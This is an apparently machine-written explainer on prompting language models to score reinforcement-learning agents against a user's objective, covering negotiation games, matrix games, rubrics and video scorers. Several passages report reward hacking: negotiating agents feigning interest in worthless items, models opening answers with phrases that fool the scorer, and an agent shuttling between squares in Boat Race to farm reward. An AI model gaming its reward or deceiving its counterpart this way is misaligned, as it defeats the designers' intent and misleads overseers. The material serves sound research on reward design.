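# Prompting language models to score agent behavior against a user's stated objective

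## Why let a language model decide the reward

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment and receives a number called the reward, and training makes the actions that led to high rewards more likely. Usually a programmer writes the formula that determines the reward. Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Design with Language Models*, used a large language model instead. The model reads a statement of what the user wants and a record of what the agent did, and its yes-or-no answer about whether the two match becomes the reward.

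People can often recognize the behavior they want, in bargaining for example, without being able to write a formula for it.

### An agent that bargains for its user

*Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) introduced a negotiation game that Kwon and colleagues later reused. Two parties divide a small pool of books, hats and balls. Each party has its own private values for the items, which add up to 10 points for the whole pool. They talk until they reach a deal or give up, and if they give up both get zero. An agent could take one of the two seats and bargain on behalf of a user.

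The state consists of what the agent has on its turn, which is the contents of the pool, its own values and the conversation so far. The action is the agent's next move, and the later version of the game allows five kinds (propose a split, insist on one, agree, disagree, end the talks). An episode is one negotiation, from first offer to agreement or breakdown. The policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in any given state, in practice a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible action.

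The reward function maps states and actions to numbers. In the original game it pays nothing until the end and then pays the points the agent won. What the agent learns to maximize is the return, the sum of rewards over the whole episode:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

Learning works by spreading the final score back over the actions that preceded it. If a negotiation lasts T steps and ends with r points, and the average over earlier negotiations is μ, the action at step t gets credit γ^(T−t) × (r − μ). The training algorithm adjusts the network to make those actions more likely if the score beat the average and less likely if it fell short. The score doesn't show which offers helped, but over thousands of episodes (Lewis and colleagues' agent had 4,086 simulated negotiations), useful moves appear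 in good outcomes more often than useless ones, so the adjustments gradually favor them.

The strongest agent combined such training with a lookahead that simulated how each candidate message would play out. Against the practice partner, a program trained to imitate human negotiators, it averaged 8.3 points, compared with 5.4 for a plain imitator. Against people it averaged 4.6, slightly below the imitator's 4.7, because the share of talks that ended in a deal fell from 76.5% to 57.2%. Lewis and colleagues found that their points-driven agents tended to rephrase the same demand turn after turn, and that people often preferred zero points to giving in. The agents also feigned interest in worthless items so that they could "concede" them later. Part of the trouble was that the practice partner tolerated stubbornness better than people do. The reward also counted only points, with no term for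 repeating demands or feigning interest.

### The reward design problem

Kwon and colleagues imagine a salary negotiation in which a working mother fighting for a livable wage wants a stubborn agent, while a new hire who hopes for a good relationship with the company wants a versatile one. It isn't obvious how a programmer would write a reward for "versatile".

To train a versatile negotiator, a programmer could reward the agent for every new proposal, but the agent would then gain by prolonging the talks. The programmer could instead reward it for never making the same proposal twice, the rule Kwon and colleagues used as a stand-in for a user so that they could check results automatically. This is a weak definition of versatility, because an agent can satisfy it by accepting the first offer it hears or by repeating a greedy demand with a single ball moved each time. If the user also cares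 about points, the programmer must decide how many points a unit of versatility is worth, which the user has never thought about. Researchers call the difficulty of specifying such a reward the reward design problem. They call it reward hacking when an agent collects the reward without doing what the designer intended.

Professionals find reward design hard too. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey in which 92% of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners said they design rewards by manual trial and error, and 89% said the resulting rewards were suboptimal. The survey, from *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues), had 24 respondents. Of these, 22 reported using trial and error, which matches the first figure. The second is harder to reproduce. The questionnaire asked whether the trained agent had behaved suboptimally, and four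 respondents answered no, so at most 83% could have answered yes. Some of the others responded by changing the learning algorithm, so they didn't all blame the reward. Seven respondents had caught an agent exploiting a loophole.

That poll is too small to prove much, but the same paper has better evidence from an experiment with 30 people who had research experience or advanced coursework in reinforcement learning. Booth and colleagues gave them a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent's task was to spend as many of its 200 steps as possible not hungry, and it could eat only when it wasn't thirsty. Participants chose four rewards, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not, and 53% chose rewards that failed to encode the task.

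One participant gave 1 to being neither hungry nor thirsty, the best state, and −1 to being both, the worst. Being hungry but not thirsty got 0.3, and being thirsty but not hungry got −0.35. Each number looks sensible alone, but the best policy under this reward is to stand at the water and drink forever. That reliably gives 0.3 a step, whereas a trip to the food risks becoming thirsty far from the water and getting −1 a step on the way back. Most of the experts (83%) likewise graded each situation by how good it looked, while the algorithm maximizes the sum of the rewards. They did this even though the task had an exact measure of success, which an objective like "versatile" doesn't have.

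### Learning the reward from people

The older way around the problem is to have people judge behavior and to fit a reward function to their judgments. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, and asked which of the two was closer to the goal. A neural network r̂ then learned to assign rewards that would explain the choices, on the assumption that

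P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(Σr̂₁) / (exp(Σr̂₁) + exp(Σr̂₂))

where Σr̂₁ and Σr̂₂ are the predicted rewards summed over each clip. The larger the gap between the sums, the surer the predicted choice. The agent trained on r̂ while people went on comparing clips of its latest behavior.

Learning a reward from human comparisons was an advance for goals that nobody can write down. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, collected in under an hour. Standard simulated robot tasks took 700 comparisons and Atari games took 5,500, at three to five seconds each. But people had to keep providing comparisons during training. When Christiano and colleagues collected them all at the start, the learned reward captured only part of the goal, and the agent exploited what it missed. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which produced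 endless rallies.

An hour of labelling is reasonable for a robot that will do backflips for years, but it's a lot to ask of someone who wants an agent for one salary negotiation. The next user, with a different objective, has to start over. The network r̂ has to learn everything about the goal from the labels, including what a backflip or a concession is. In the bargaining game, Kwon and colleagues found that a small network of this general kind, trained on yes-or-no labels instead of comparisons, needed hundreds more labelled negotiations to match the accuracy a language model reached with three.

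### Language in the loop before 2023

Two earlier projects had already brought language into the training of agents, and each lacked something the later method supplied.

Goyal, Niekum and Mooney (2019), in *Using Natural Language for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which an agent acting at random almost never reaches the goal. They gave the agent an instruction such as "Jump over the skull while going to the left" and added a small bonus to its reward based on how well its actions matched the instruction. The bonus came from a network trained on 6,870 crowd-written descriptions of game clips. The network took the instruction and the share of steps on which the agent had used each action, and estimated the probability that the two were related (p_R) or unrelated (p_U). With φ = p_R − p_U, the bonus at each step was γφ(now)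 − φ(one step earlier), so the agent was rewarded when the match improved. On 15 tasks, agents with the bonus completed an average of about 1,529 successful episodes in 500,000 steps, roughly 69% more than the 903 completed without it.

Goyal and colleagues used language only to add a bonus to the game's own reward of 1 for reaching the goal. They chose the form of the bonus because it leaves the best policy unchanged. Such a bonus can help an agent reach its goal sooner, but it can't specify what the goal is, which is what the new hire needs.

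Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021) came closer in *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, which used a language model to judge behavior. They annotated 25 text adventure games for immoral acts such as theft and murder, which the games often ignore or reward. They then gave each action the agent was considering, written as a short sentence beginning with "I", to RoBERTa, a modestly sized language model fine-tuned on a dataset of everyday moral judgments. If the model's immorality score passed a threshold, the program subtracted 10 from the agent's estimate of that action's value, effectively banning it. The agents' average immorality score per episode fell from 3.13 to 1.90, with almost no loss of progress in the games.

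Hendrycks and colleagues also tried using the judgment in the reward, subtracting 0.5 for each flagged action. This worked less well than banning the actions, with a score of 2.15. Even with perfect flags taken from the annotations, the penalty brought the score down only to 1.26, while banning brought it to 0.13. So where a program can rule out an action in advance, ruling it out may be better than penalizing it. But versatility is a property of a whole negotiation, not of any single offer, so there is nothing to ban in advance and the judgment has to come afterward. The other limitation is that the moral standard came from RoBERTa's fine-tuning data, so a user with a different standard would have needed a new dataset and another round of fine-tuning.

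### The prompt and the training loop

Kwon and colleagues moved the standard out of the model's weights and into its prompt. Their scorer (the language model that judges the agent) was text-davinci-002, a GPT-3 model from 2022, used as it came, with no further training. For each episode it receives one piece of text made of four strings joined end to end:

- ρ₁, a description of the task, such as the rules of the bargaining game.
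- ρ₂, the user's objective, either as a description or as a few labelled examples. For "versatile" it was three sample negotiations, each with a yes or no and a short explanation.
- ρ₃, a transcript of what the agent has just done.
- ρ₄, a question asking whether the behavior in ρ₃ meets the objective in ρ₂.

Two small hand-written programs connect this text to the training. A parser f turns the states and actions of the episode into the transcript, and a parser g turns the scorer's answer into a number, 1 for yes and 0 for no. In the notation of the paper, where A* is the set of all strings, the language model is simply a function from A* to A*, and the reward is

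reward = g(LLM(ρ₁ρ₂ρ₃ρ₄)), with ρ₃ = f(episode).

The user writes ρ₂ once, before training starts, and takes no part in the training loop. In each pass through the loop, the agent plays an episode, f converts it to text, the scorer outputs an answer, g converts that answer to a 1 or a 0, and the learning algorithm updates the agent's policy. Only the source of r differs from the earlier version of the bargaining game. The credit formula still works with a 1 or a 0 in place of the points, so any reinforcement learning algorithm will do. Kwon and colleagues used DQN, a value-estimating method, for simple one-move games and REINFORCE, the method described above, for negotiation.

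The working mother and the new hire can now use all the same code and differ only in ρ₂. Three examples may be enough because a model trained on a vast amount of human writing already has a usable notion of what people mean by "stubborn" or "versatile", so the examples only have to identify it. This assumption has to be tested, and it mostly held for the 2022 model. In negotiation, the scorer's labels were right about 90% of the time, compared with 50% for a small network trained on the same three examples.

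This arrangement has some predictable drawbacks. The agent gets only one bit of reward per episode, with no indication of which offer earned it, and a wrong label trains the agent as effectively as a right one. The points also no longer count toward the reward, so an agent trained to be versatile earns a full reward for a versatile negotiation that leaves its user with almost nothing, unless the user's objective rules that out.

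### Scoring behavior and writing reward code

A language model can also write the reward function as a program. In *Eureka*, Ma and colleagues gave GPT-4 the source code of a robot simulator and a description of the task. In each of five rounds, they had it write 16 candidate reward functions, trained agents on them, and fed the best candidate back for revision. The resulting rewards beat those written by human experts on 83% of 29 tasks. Text2Reward also turns a description into executable code. Su, Sun and Yu (2026) describe both methods in *The End of Reward Engineering*.

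Code is far faster and cheaper to run than a language model. Su and colleagues estimate that a GPT-4 call takes one to ten seconds and costs one to ten cents, while a simple reward function takes microseconds. They consider a call per episode prohibitive, which seems too strong for short training runs. At their prices, labelling all 4,086 of Lewis and colleagues' practice negotiations would cost between about $40 and $410. Calling GPT-4 at every step would cost far more, at least $5,000 for a single 500,000-step run of Montezuma's Revenge.

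The two approaches also suit different objectives. Generated code can only combine quantities that the simulator exposes, such as the position of a fingertip. Eureka's main procedure then picks the best candidate with a fitness function, a measure of success that someone must already have programmed. Such a measure exists for spinning a pen, but a user who wants the agent to "be a versatile negotiator" couldn't write one. A language model that scores behavior directly needs only a transcript in which a reader could see whether the agent negotiated versatilely.

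## Stating the objective in a prompt

Of the four strings in the prompt, only ρ₂ has to come from the user. In the negotiation game the agent goes by the name Alice and her partner is Bob. The new hire who wants Alice to be versatile could write ρ₂ in several ways:

- A named concept, such as "Alice should be versatile." This takes no effort, and it works as long as the scorer applies the name the way the user would.
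- A description, such as "Alice should change her offer whenever Bob turns it down." This suits a user who can put the rule into words, and it narrows down what the name leaves open.
- Labelled examples, meaning a few past negotiations marked yes or no. They suit a user who recognizes versatile bargaining but can't define it.
- Labelled examples with explanations, in which each yes or no comes with a short reason. A negotiation has many features, and the reason picks out the one that decided the matter.
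- A list of criteria, such as "never repeats an offer" and "finishes with at least four points". This suits an objective with several parts, because the scorer can check each part separately.

Kwon and colleagues named the objective when it was a well-known concept and gave examples when it was difficult to define. They tried names on small textbook games. A user who finds both approaches hard can have a language model ask questions to draw out the objective.

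### Named concepts in the matrix games

In a matrix game, two players each choose one of two moves at the same time, and the two choices together determine what each player gets. Kwon and colleagues used the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken, Stag Hunt and Battle of the Sexes. In Chicken, two drivers speed toward each other. A driver who swerves while the other goes straight loses face, but if neither swerves, they crash.

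The agent in this experiment chose the moves of both players, so its whole task was to pick one of four outcomes. The prompt gave the objective by name, and there were four of them:

- Total welfare: the sum of the two payoffs is as large as possible.
- Equality: both players get the same payoff.
- Rawlsian fairness, after the philosopher John Rawls: the smaller of the two payoffs is as large as possible.
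- Pareto-optimality: no other outcome makes one player better off without making the other worse off.

With the payoffs that the experiment used for Chicken, the correct answers are these:

| Outcome | Payoffs | Sum | Smaller payoff | Total welfare | Equality | Rawlsian fairness | Pareto-optimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: both swerve | (2, 2) | 4 | 2 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| B: only player 1 swerves | (1, 3) | 4 | 1 | yes | no | no | yes |
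| C: only player 2 swerves | (3, 1) | 4 | 1 | yes | no | no | yes |
| D: neither swerves | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | no | yes | no | no |

Only the last column needs explanation. Moving from A to B raises player 2's payoff from 2 to 3 but lowers player 1's from 2 to 1, and every other move among A, B and C also lowers at least one player's payoff. D fails because A is better for both players.

If the objective is equality, a scorer that applies the definition perfectly gives the agent the same score for D, the crash, as for A, so the agent has no reason to avoid the worst outcome in the game. Changing the scorer won't help, because the fault is in the objective. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (Hosseini and Khanna, 2025) gives a similar case with goods to divide between two people. An equal division gives each person 35 points, although another would give them 45 and 65.

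Some users would still choose the 35. Perfectly equal divisions were the most common kind of human answer in Hosseini and Khanna's comparison data (12.4% of responses), even though in almost every problem they left possible gains unused. So the word "equality" alone doesn't show whether a user has stated a reasonable objective or made a mistake.

The choice among the other names matters less often. *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares total welfare, Rawlsian fairness and a third measure of joint benefit across 1,535 realistic scenarios built on games like these. All three measures had the same best outcomes in 90% of the scenarios, and every disagreement was in Chicken. In that game, total welfare is often equal for mutual restraint and for one side giving way, as it is for A, B and C above, while Rawlsian fairness is highest for mutual restraint alone.

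### How the 2022 scorer did

For each game and objective, Kwon and colleagues listed the four outcomes as multiple-choice options, asked which satisfied the objective, and told the model to think step by step. The prompt did not name the game, and it ended with the start of a definition ("Total welfare is") for the model to complete. For comparison, they used a second prompt in which they left out the objective and asked only which options the players should select.

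An answer that included any wrong outcome scored zero. Other answers apparently earned the fraction of the correct outcomes they included, since that rule reproduces the paper's scores for random guessing, which average 0.125. The model scored 0.61 with the objective stated and 0.19 without it. Without an objective, it often made up payoffs and reasoned incoherently, so a score close to random guessing isn't surprising. Because of the scoring rule, the 0.61 isn't comparable with the 90% of correct labels in negotiation.

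The trained agents were more accurate than the labels because an agent needs only one acceptable outcome, whereas the scorer had to find them all. The agents' accuracy was 0.88 with the objective stated (perfect for total welfare and equality, 0.75 for the other two) and 0.54 without it. Suppose the scorer, asked about Pareto-optimality in Chicken, approves A but overlooks B and C. Its answer scores one third, but the agent is rewarded only for A, learns to pick A, and is right every time. If the scorer instead approves A and D, the agent may learn to pick D, which is wrong. In this game, then, omissions do no harm as long as the scorer approves at least one correct outcome and no wrong ones.

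The 0.54 is also less impressive than it looks, because in Chicken an agent that picked an outcome at random would satisfy total welfare and Pareto-optimality three times in four, equality half the time and Rawlsian fairness one time in four, an average of 56%.

These games are famous, so the model might have been recalling the answers from its training text. To check, Kwon and colleagues shuffled the payoffs among the pairs of moves, so that in Chicken the first option had payoffs of (3, 1) and the second (2, 2). Accuracy fell for most of the objectives, which would not have happened if the model had worked only from the numbers. Stating the objective raised label accuracy by 48 points in the usual arrangement and by 36 points in the shuffled one.

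The model completed three of the four half-finished definitions correctly, but it defined Rawlsian fairness as the minimum reward a player could get if the other player maximized their own reward. That confuses Rawls's idea with a similar-sounding one from game theory. Read literally, the model's definition points to the 1 that the swerving driver gets in B or C, not the shared 2 in A. The model also sometimes misapplied correct definitions to the outcomes.

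Nobody seems to have repeated this experiment with a newer model as the scorer, but Hosseini and Khanna found the same kinds of error in 2024 models that they asked to divide goods among people. The models misused definitions of fairness, and their answers changed when the goods or people appeared in a different order. When the prompt told them to care about minimizing inequality, GPT-4o minimized it in about 17% of its answers, and three other models did far worse. Two of the four did much better when choosing from a menu of ready-made divisions, which is closer to a scorer's job. When asked to choose the fairest division, GPT-4o picked the perfectly equal one more than 60% of the time on every problem, although it had rarely produced such divisions itself.

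The sensitivity to order has since shrunk. In one of Cobben and colleagues' games, two copies of a model must pick the same option without communicating. Shuffling the options lowered performance by 10.5 points on average, but by only 3 to 6 points for advanced models such as GPT-5.2. These models were playing the game, not scoring it. Still, the matrix games require only small sums over four options, so a current model would almost certainly get them right. A better model would also approve the crash more reliably when the stated objective is "equality".

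### Writing the standard out

If a prompt only names the objective, the scoring model has to define it, but the user can supply a definition instead. *UDHRBench* (Raad, Morssy and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this helps when the standard is already well known. Human annotators judged 4,496 chatbot answers against the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and the study then tested whether four language models could reproduce the verdicts on the clear-cut cases. One prompt told the model only to act as an expert on the Declaration. A second added principles such as dignity and non-discrimination, and a third added those principles and four labelled examples.

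Including principles or examples in the prompt hardly mattered for three of the four models. On a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.888 with the name alone, 0.890 with principles and 0.898 with examples, and the scores for the Google and xAI models changed about as little. Their training data presumably covered the Declaration well enough already. A description should help more with "versatile," because no training text records what a particular new hire means by it.

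The fourth model, Fanar, from Qatar, was far too lenient. It caught 32% of the violations with the name alone, 26% with the principles added and 45% with the examples. Raad and colleagues concluded that the examples mostly changed a model's threshold for calling something a violation, and that they helped most when that threshold had been wrong.

Models drew that line in very different places. Annotators had marked some answers as only partly in keeping with the Declaration, and Raad and colleagues had the models accept or reject 711 of them. Given the same prompt, which included the principles, GPT-4o-mini rejected 62% and Fanar accepted 91%. The examples brought the models somewhat closer together but didn't change their order from strictest to most lenient. Switching to a different scorer may therefore change the objective even if its wording stays the same. General principles don't specify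 how to score a mixed case. A rule that did, such as rejecting any answer that endorses a violation, might help more.

### Examples and explanations

A user can give examples instead of defining the objective, but a handful of examples always fits more than one rule. For example, a user might label a negotiation "stubborn" when Alice repeats one offer until Bob gives in. The reason could be that she repeated herself, that she won, or that the talks took a long time. The user can specify which in one sentence of explanation. In the ultimatum game, removing the explanation from a single example lowered the scorer's label accuracy by about 32 points.

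Kwon and colleagues tested how much the wording of such a prompt matters, using the "stubborn" style. Their own prompt, with three explained examples, gave a label accuracy of 0.97. They then changed one ingredient at a time:

- They replaced "stubborn" with "headstrong", "obstinate" and the rare word "froward". Accuracy averaged 0.91.
- They drew three new example negotiations, trying a mixed set, a set with only yes labels and a set with only no labels. Accuracy averaged 0.93.
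- They wrote two other plausible sets of explanations, and also tried leaving explanations out. Accuracy averaged 0.79.

The supervised baseline, a small network trained on the same three examples, scored 0.58, so even the weakest variation did better on average. The test covers only one style, though, and an easy one, since the scorer averaged 0.90 over all four styles. The 0.79 also appears to combine results for reworded and missing explanations, so it is hard to tell how much worse the scorer would do if an ordinary user explained things a little differently from a researcher.

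The explanations mattered more than the keyword or the choice of negotiations, so users can't entirely avoid putting the rule into words. The examples help, because most people find it easier to explain why a particular negotiation was stubborn than to define stubbornness.

The task description, ρ₁, mattered less. When Kwon and colleagues removed it from the ultimatum game prompt, label accuracy rose by 8% and agent accuracy by 9% with one explained example, but they fell by 4.4% and 5.3% with ten unexplained examples. Kwon and colleagues drew no firm conclusion from such small changes in opposite directions. The description probably mattered less because the examples already show how the game works. This wouldn't hold for the matrix games, where the scorer needs the payoffs in the task description to answer.

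### Lists of criteria

Since 2025, researchers have increasingly stated objectives as rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a scorer can check one by one. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used them to train a language model to answer questions in medicine and science. Each question had its own list of 7 to 20 criteria. For a question about treating a patient with dangerously acidic blood, one essential criterion was that the answer recommend about 150 units (mEq) of sodium bicarbonate over the first four hours. If cⱼ is 1 when the answer meets criterion j and 0 when it doesn't, and wⱼ is the weight of that criterion, the reward is

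r = Σwⱼcⱼ / Σwⱼ

The new hire might write four criteria: Alice never repeats an offer (weight 3), gives something up after a refusal (2), reaches a deal (2) and keeps at least four points (3). The last criterion makes points count again, but if Alice varies her offers, concedes and then closes a deal that leaves her with nothing, she still scores 7/10. To set the weights, the user also has to decide how many points versatility is worth, as the programmer did.

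One way around this is to show the scorer the whole list and ask for a single rating from 1 to 10, which gave Gunjal and colleagues their best results overall. This could also work with a yes-or-no question, by putting the list in ρ₂ and leaving the question in ρ₄ unchanged. Another option is to penalize the agent for breaking certain criteria, whatever else it does.

On HealthBench, a medical test, the best model trained with rubrics scored up to 31% higher than one trained on a bare rating from 1 to 10. HealthBench grades answers against doctors' rubrics, which probably favors a model trained on rubrics. On a multiple-choice science test, the gain was at most 7%. In a smaller comparison on HealthBench, a model trained on a bare rating scored 23.9%. Training with rubrics raised the score to 32.0% when a language model wrote them unaided, 35.9% when it wrote them with a reference answer,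 and 34.8% when humans wrote them. One generic rubric for every question did worse than separate rubrics. In another test, keeping only the essential criteria lowered the score from 37.2% to 34.9%, while dropping the importance labels raised it to 38.8%. The criteria therefore deserve more of the user's attention than their importance labels.

When people leave something out of their scoring criteria, it is usually a behavior they don't want. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu et al., 2025) cites models that learned to open with remarks such as "The following advice is the most relevant", which often fooled the scorer. Few people would think to forbid that in advance. Rezaei and colleagues therefore had a language model compare pairs of answers throughout training and add new criteria based on the differences it found. On AlpacaEval, a test of general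 helpfulness, the model trained this way won 55.0% of its comparisons, while the one trained with only the original human-written criteria won 46.4%.

All of this evidence comes from scoring written answers. Gunjal and colleagues say that dialogue, tool use and other agent tasks still need testing. A transcript may well be harder to check, since checking a criterion like "never repeats an offer" means comparing every offer with all the earlier ones.

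Rubrics for agents appeared in 2026. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) scores programming agents on criteria such as not repeating useless tests, and *TRCA* (2026) applies criteria to every step an agent takes. *RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026) scores complete episodes in which language-model agents use tools such as web search, with separate criteria for the choice of tool, the inputs to it, the final response and helpfulness. With these scores as the reward, Qwen3-8B's average risk on four safety tests fell from 52.7% to 15.9%, compared with 26.0% when the reward was a single safe-or-unsafe verdict from another model. The advantage was smaller on a larger Qwen model (24.8% against 27.7%). Ordinary programs checked every criterion except one about refusals, so the result supports breaking an objective into parts but gives little evidence of how well a language model can check those parts in a transcript.

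### Rules for a user writing an objective

- Start with the name if there is one, and have the scorer define it before it judges anything. If the definition is wrong, as it was for Rawlsian fairness, write the correct one into the prompt.
- Look for the worst behavior that would still earn a yes. For "equality" it was the crash, and for "versatile" it is giving everything away. Add a condition that rules it out.
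- Give each example a reason that names the deciding feature. "Yes, because Alice made a different offer each time" is more useful than "Yes, she was versatile".
- Include a case close to the line, and state which way doubtful cases should go.
- Leave out criteria that every episode meets. The instructions for writing criteria in *DRACO* (2026), a training method for agents, point out that such a criterion teaches the agent nothing.
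- Before training, label a few transcripts by hand and compare the scorer's labels with them. Set some aside while adjusting the wording. Kwon and colleagues tuned their matrix prompt on Battle of the Sexes and then kept its structure fixed for the other games.
- Change one thing in a transcript and see whether the label changes with it. The researchers behind *MetaRubric* (2026) check scorers this way, by removing the evidence a criterion requires and seeing whether the scorer still gives credit. For "versatile", replace Alice's second offer with a copy of her first. If the scorer still answers yes, the objective needs rewriting or the scorer needs replacing.
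- Once training is under way, read some of the episodes that earned a yes. An agent that has found a loophole will be using it there, and the user can add a criterion against it and start again.

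## Turning an episode into text and the answer into a reward

Once the user has written ρ₂, a programmer still has to write the two parsers. The transcript parser f determines what the scorer can read, and the answer parser g converts the scorer's reply into the agent's reward.

### What the transcript has to contain

A transcript can hold the whole episode or only its outcome, and the right choice depends on the objective. Kwon and colleagues trained a negotiator, Alice, in four styles: push-over, competitive, versatile and stubborn. They defined Alice as a push-over if she gets fewer points than her partner, Bob, and as competitive if she gets more, so the final deal is enough to judge either style. Judging whether she was versatile or stubborn requires her successive offers.

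The scorer may also need information that the players keep from each other. In one of the sample negotiations, Alice and Bob divide a book, a hat and three balls. The hat is worth 7 points to each of them. Each ball is worth 1 to Alice and nothing to Bob, and the book is worth 3 to Bob and nothing to Alice. Alice ends up with the book and two balls, for 2 points, and Bob with the hat and one ball, for 7. A reader who saw only the split might think Alice had won, because she has more items. To judge whether a player was "competitive", the scorer needs both sets of values or the final points.

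Alice never sees Bob's values, but a scorer that judges her afterward can be shown them. If it is, her label depends partly on something hidden from her, so she can only learn what works on average. When the objective is "versatile", the values don't matter, and it may be safer to leave them out, because a scorer shown Alice's 2 points might mark her down for a bad deal.

Some faults show up only over many steps. Grid worlds, small boards on which an agent moves one square at a time, make this easy to see because a program can draw them in text characters. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, had language models play a set of these games as the agent. One of them, Boat Race, looks roughly like this:

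```
#####
#A> #
#^#v#
# < #
#####
```

Here # is a wall, A is the boat, and the arrows are tiles that give a reward when the boat steps onto them. The designer wants the boat to complete laps. In one 50-step episode, GPT-5-mini moved back and forth between two squares from step 37 on, repeatedly collecting the reward from the same arrow. A single step onto an arrow looks like part of a real lap, and a step back could be a correction. A scorer that reads the whole path can detect that the boat isn't progressing around the course, though Çağatan and Zhao didn't test one.

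The drawing also has to be readable. In another of the games, the tile marked I switches the agent off. Çağatan and Zhao deliberately left the symbols unexplained, and one model took the tile for an object to collect. A key to the symbols deals with this problem. Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, included one with the text drawings of an apple-farming game that they gave a scorer. In a third game, GPT-5-mini wrongly concluded that it was lined up with the safe gap and moved upward while beneath a lava tile. Listing positions as numbers as well may help with this kind of mistake. *Reinforced Language Models for Sequential Decision Making* (2025) describes games presented to a model both as a character grid and as a list of coordinates.

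### Episodes that have to be seen

Other episodes have no natural text version. If a robot arm is supposed to put a ring on a peg, describing the result in text already requires determining whether the ring is on the peg, which is the scorer's job. A vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, can take the video as input instead.

In *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors*, Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023) asked the model Flamingo yes-or-no questions about short clips, such as whether the agent had placed a cactus to the left of a sofa. Flamingo did little better than chance in a simulated house until they fine-tuned it on about 547,000 episodes that people had labelled. Its balanced accuracy was then 83.4% on familiar tasks but only 59.3% on new ones. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on successes and the accuracy on failures, so guessing gives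 50%.

Each clip had only eight frames, so Du and colleagues had to combine the verdicts on several clips into one label. For robot tasks, where success means moving an object to the right place, they counted an episode as a success if the first clip got a no and the last got a yes. For tasks defined by a behavior, a yes on any clip was enough. This second rule produces more false successes as episodes get longer. If 5% of failed clips wrongly get a yes, and the errors are independent, an episode of ten failed clips has a 40% chance of passing. Neither rule would work for "versatile", because Alice might repeat an offer from one clip in another.

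Du and colleagues also trained policies to imitate only the robot demonstrations that Flamingo judged successful. The policies succeeded on 55% to 75% of attempts, depending on the task.

Current models need much less preparation. In *RoboJev*, Chen (2026) fine-tuned a 27-billion-parameter model to judge robot videos from ten frames spread over the attempt, plus the last frame from any other camera. The fine-tuned model had a balanced accuracy of 95.2% on 268 new episodes from a robot it had seen in training. GPT-6 Astra, without fine-tuning and with only four frames, scored 93.3%. Fine-tuning helped with the familiar robot, but on 459 episodes from unfamiliar labs and robots, the fine-tuned model scored 78.2%, slightly below its base model's 79.4%.

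The history matters in video too. Chen found that, on the unfamiliar robots, the model scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 89% of the time with ten frames and 78% with only the final frame. Even with the full video, a person who labelled 200 videos from public datasets couldn't tell in 65 of them whether the robot had succeeded. A scorer should probably have a "can't tell" option for such cases. Chen has written the code for using RoboJev as a reward but hasn't yet measured how well agents learn from it.

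### Reading the answer

When the examples in a prompt end in "Yes" or "No", the scorer's output usually does too, so Kwon and colleagues' parser g only had to search for one of those words. In the matrix games, where the prompt had no examples, the outputs varied so much that the researchers read them by hand, which is practical for a few dozen outputs but not for thousands.

A simple word search also fails when the scorer explains its answer. "Yes, Alice changed her second offer, but she repeated it later, so no" contains both "yes" and "no". It's safer to ask for the verdict on a separate line, after a fixed word such as "Label:", and to have g read only that line.

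Some replies will still be unusable. Kwon and colleagues, who rarely saw one, skipped the episode during training and left it out of their accuracy figures. This is better than recording a 0, which would penalize the agent for the scorer's formatting mistake. But skipping is harmless only if the failures are unrelated to the agent's behavior. If the scorer refuses to judge threats, for example, an agent that makes threats gets no reward signal about them, and the accuracy figures won't show the gap. A programmer should therefore count the skipped episodes and read a few.

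Whether the scorer should reason before it answers depends on the objective. Kwon and colleagues had it reason first in both the ultimatum game and the matrix games. For the objective "versatile", writing out the comparisons between offers should make the scorer less likely to miss a repeated offer.

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, found that models rating chatbot answers from 1 to 9 were often less accurate when they reasoned first. When the ratings were averaged over the model's possible ratings, leaving out the reasoning gave better results in 30 of 40 comparisons. On one benchmark, GPT-4o picked the better of two answers 88.0% of the time without reasoning and 87.4% with it, while the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B fell from 79.3% to 72.7%. The likely cause is that a model commits to the first line of reasoning it writes,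 which narrows the spread of its possible ratings. The result may not carry over to transcripts, because these were 2024 models judging general quality, which is more a matter of impression than checking for a repeated offer.

### Graded labels

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word) before it outputs one. A yes-or-no label throws most of this information away. Kwon and colleagues suggested using the probabilities as a graded reward but left it for future work. The simplest version is

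p = P("yes") / (P("yes") + P("no"))

where the division removes the probability that the model gave to other words. Suppose the scorer reads three negotiations:

| Negotiation | P("yes") | P("no") | Yes-or-no label | Graded label p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 1 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0 | 0.47 |

The yes-or-no labels rate negotiations 1 and 2 as equally good and negotiation 3 as a failure, although the scorer gave 2 and 3 nearly the same score. If earlier episodes averaged 0.5, the credit for the last action in each negotiation is 0.5, 0.5 and −0.5 with yes-or-no labels, and 0.40, 0.03 and −0.03 with graded ones. With graded labels, the agent therefore learns a lot from negotiation 1, where the score is clear, and almost nothing from 2 and 3, where it is doubtful.

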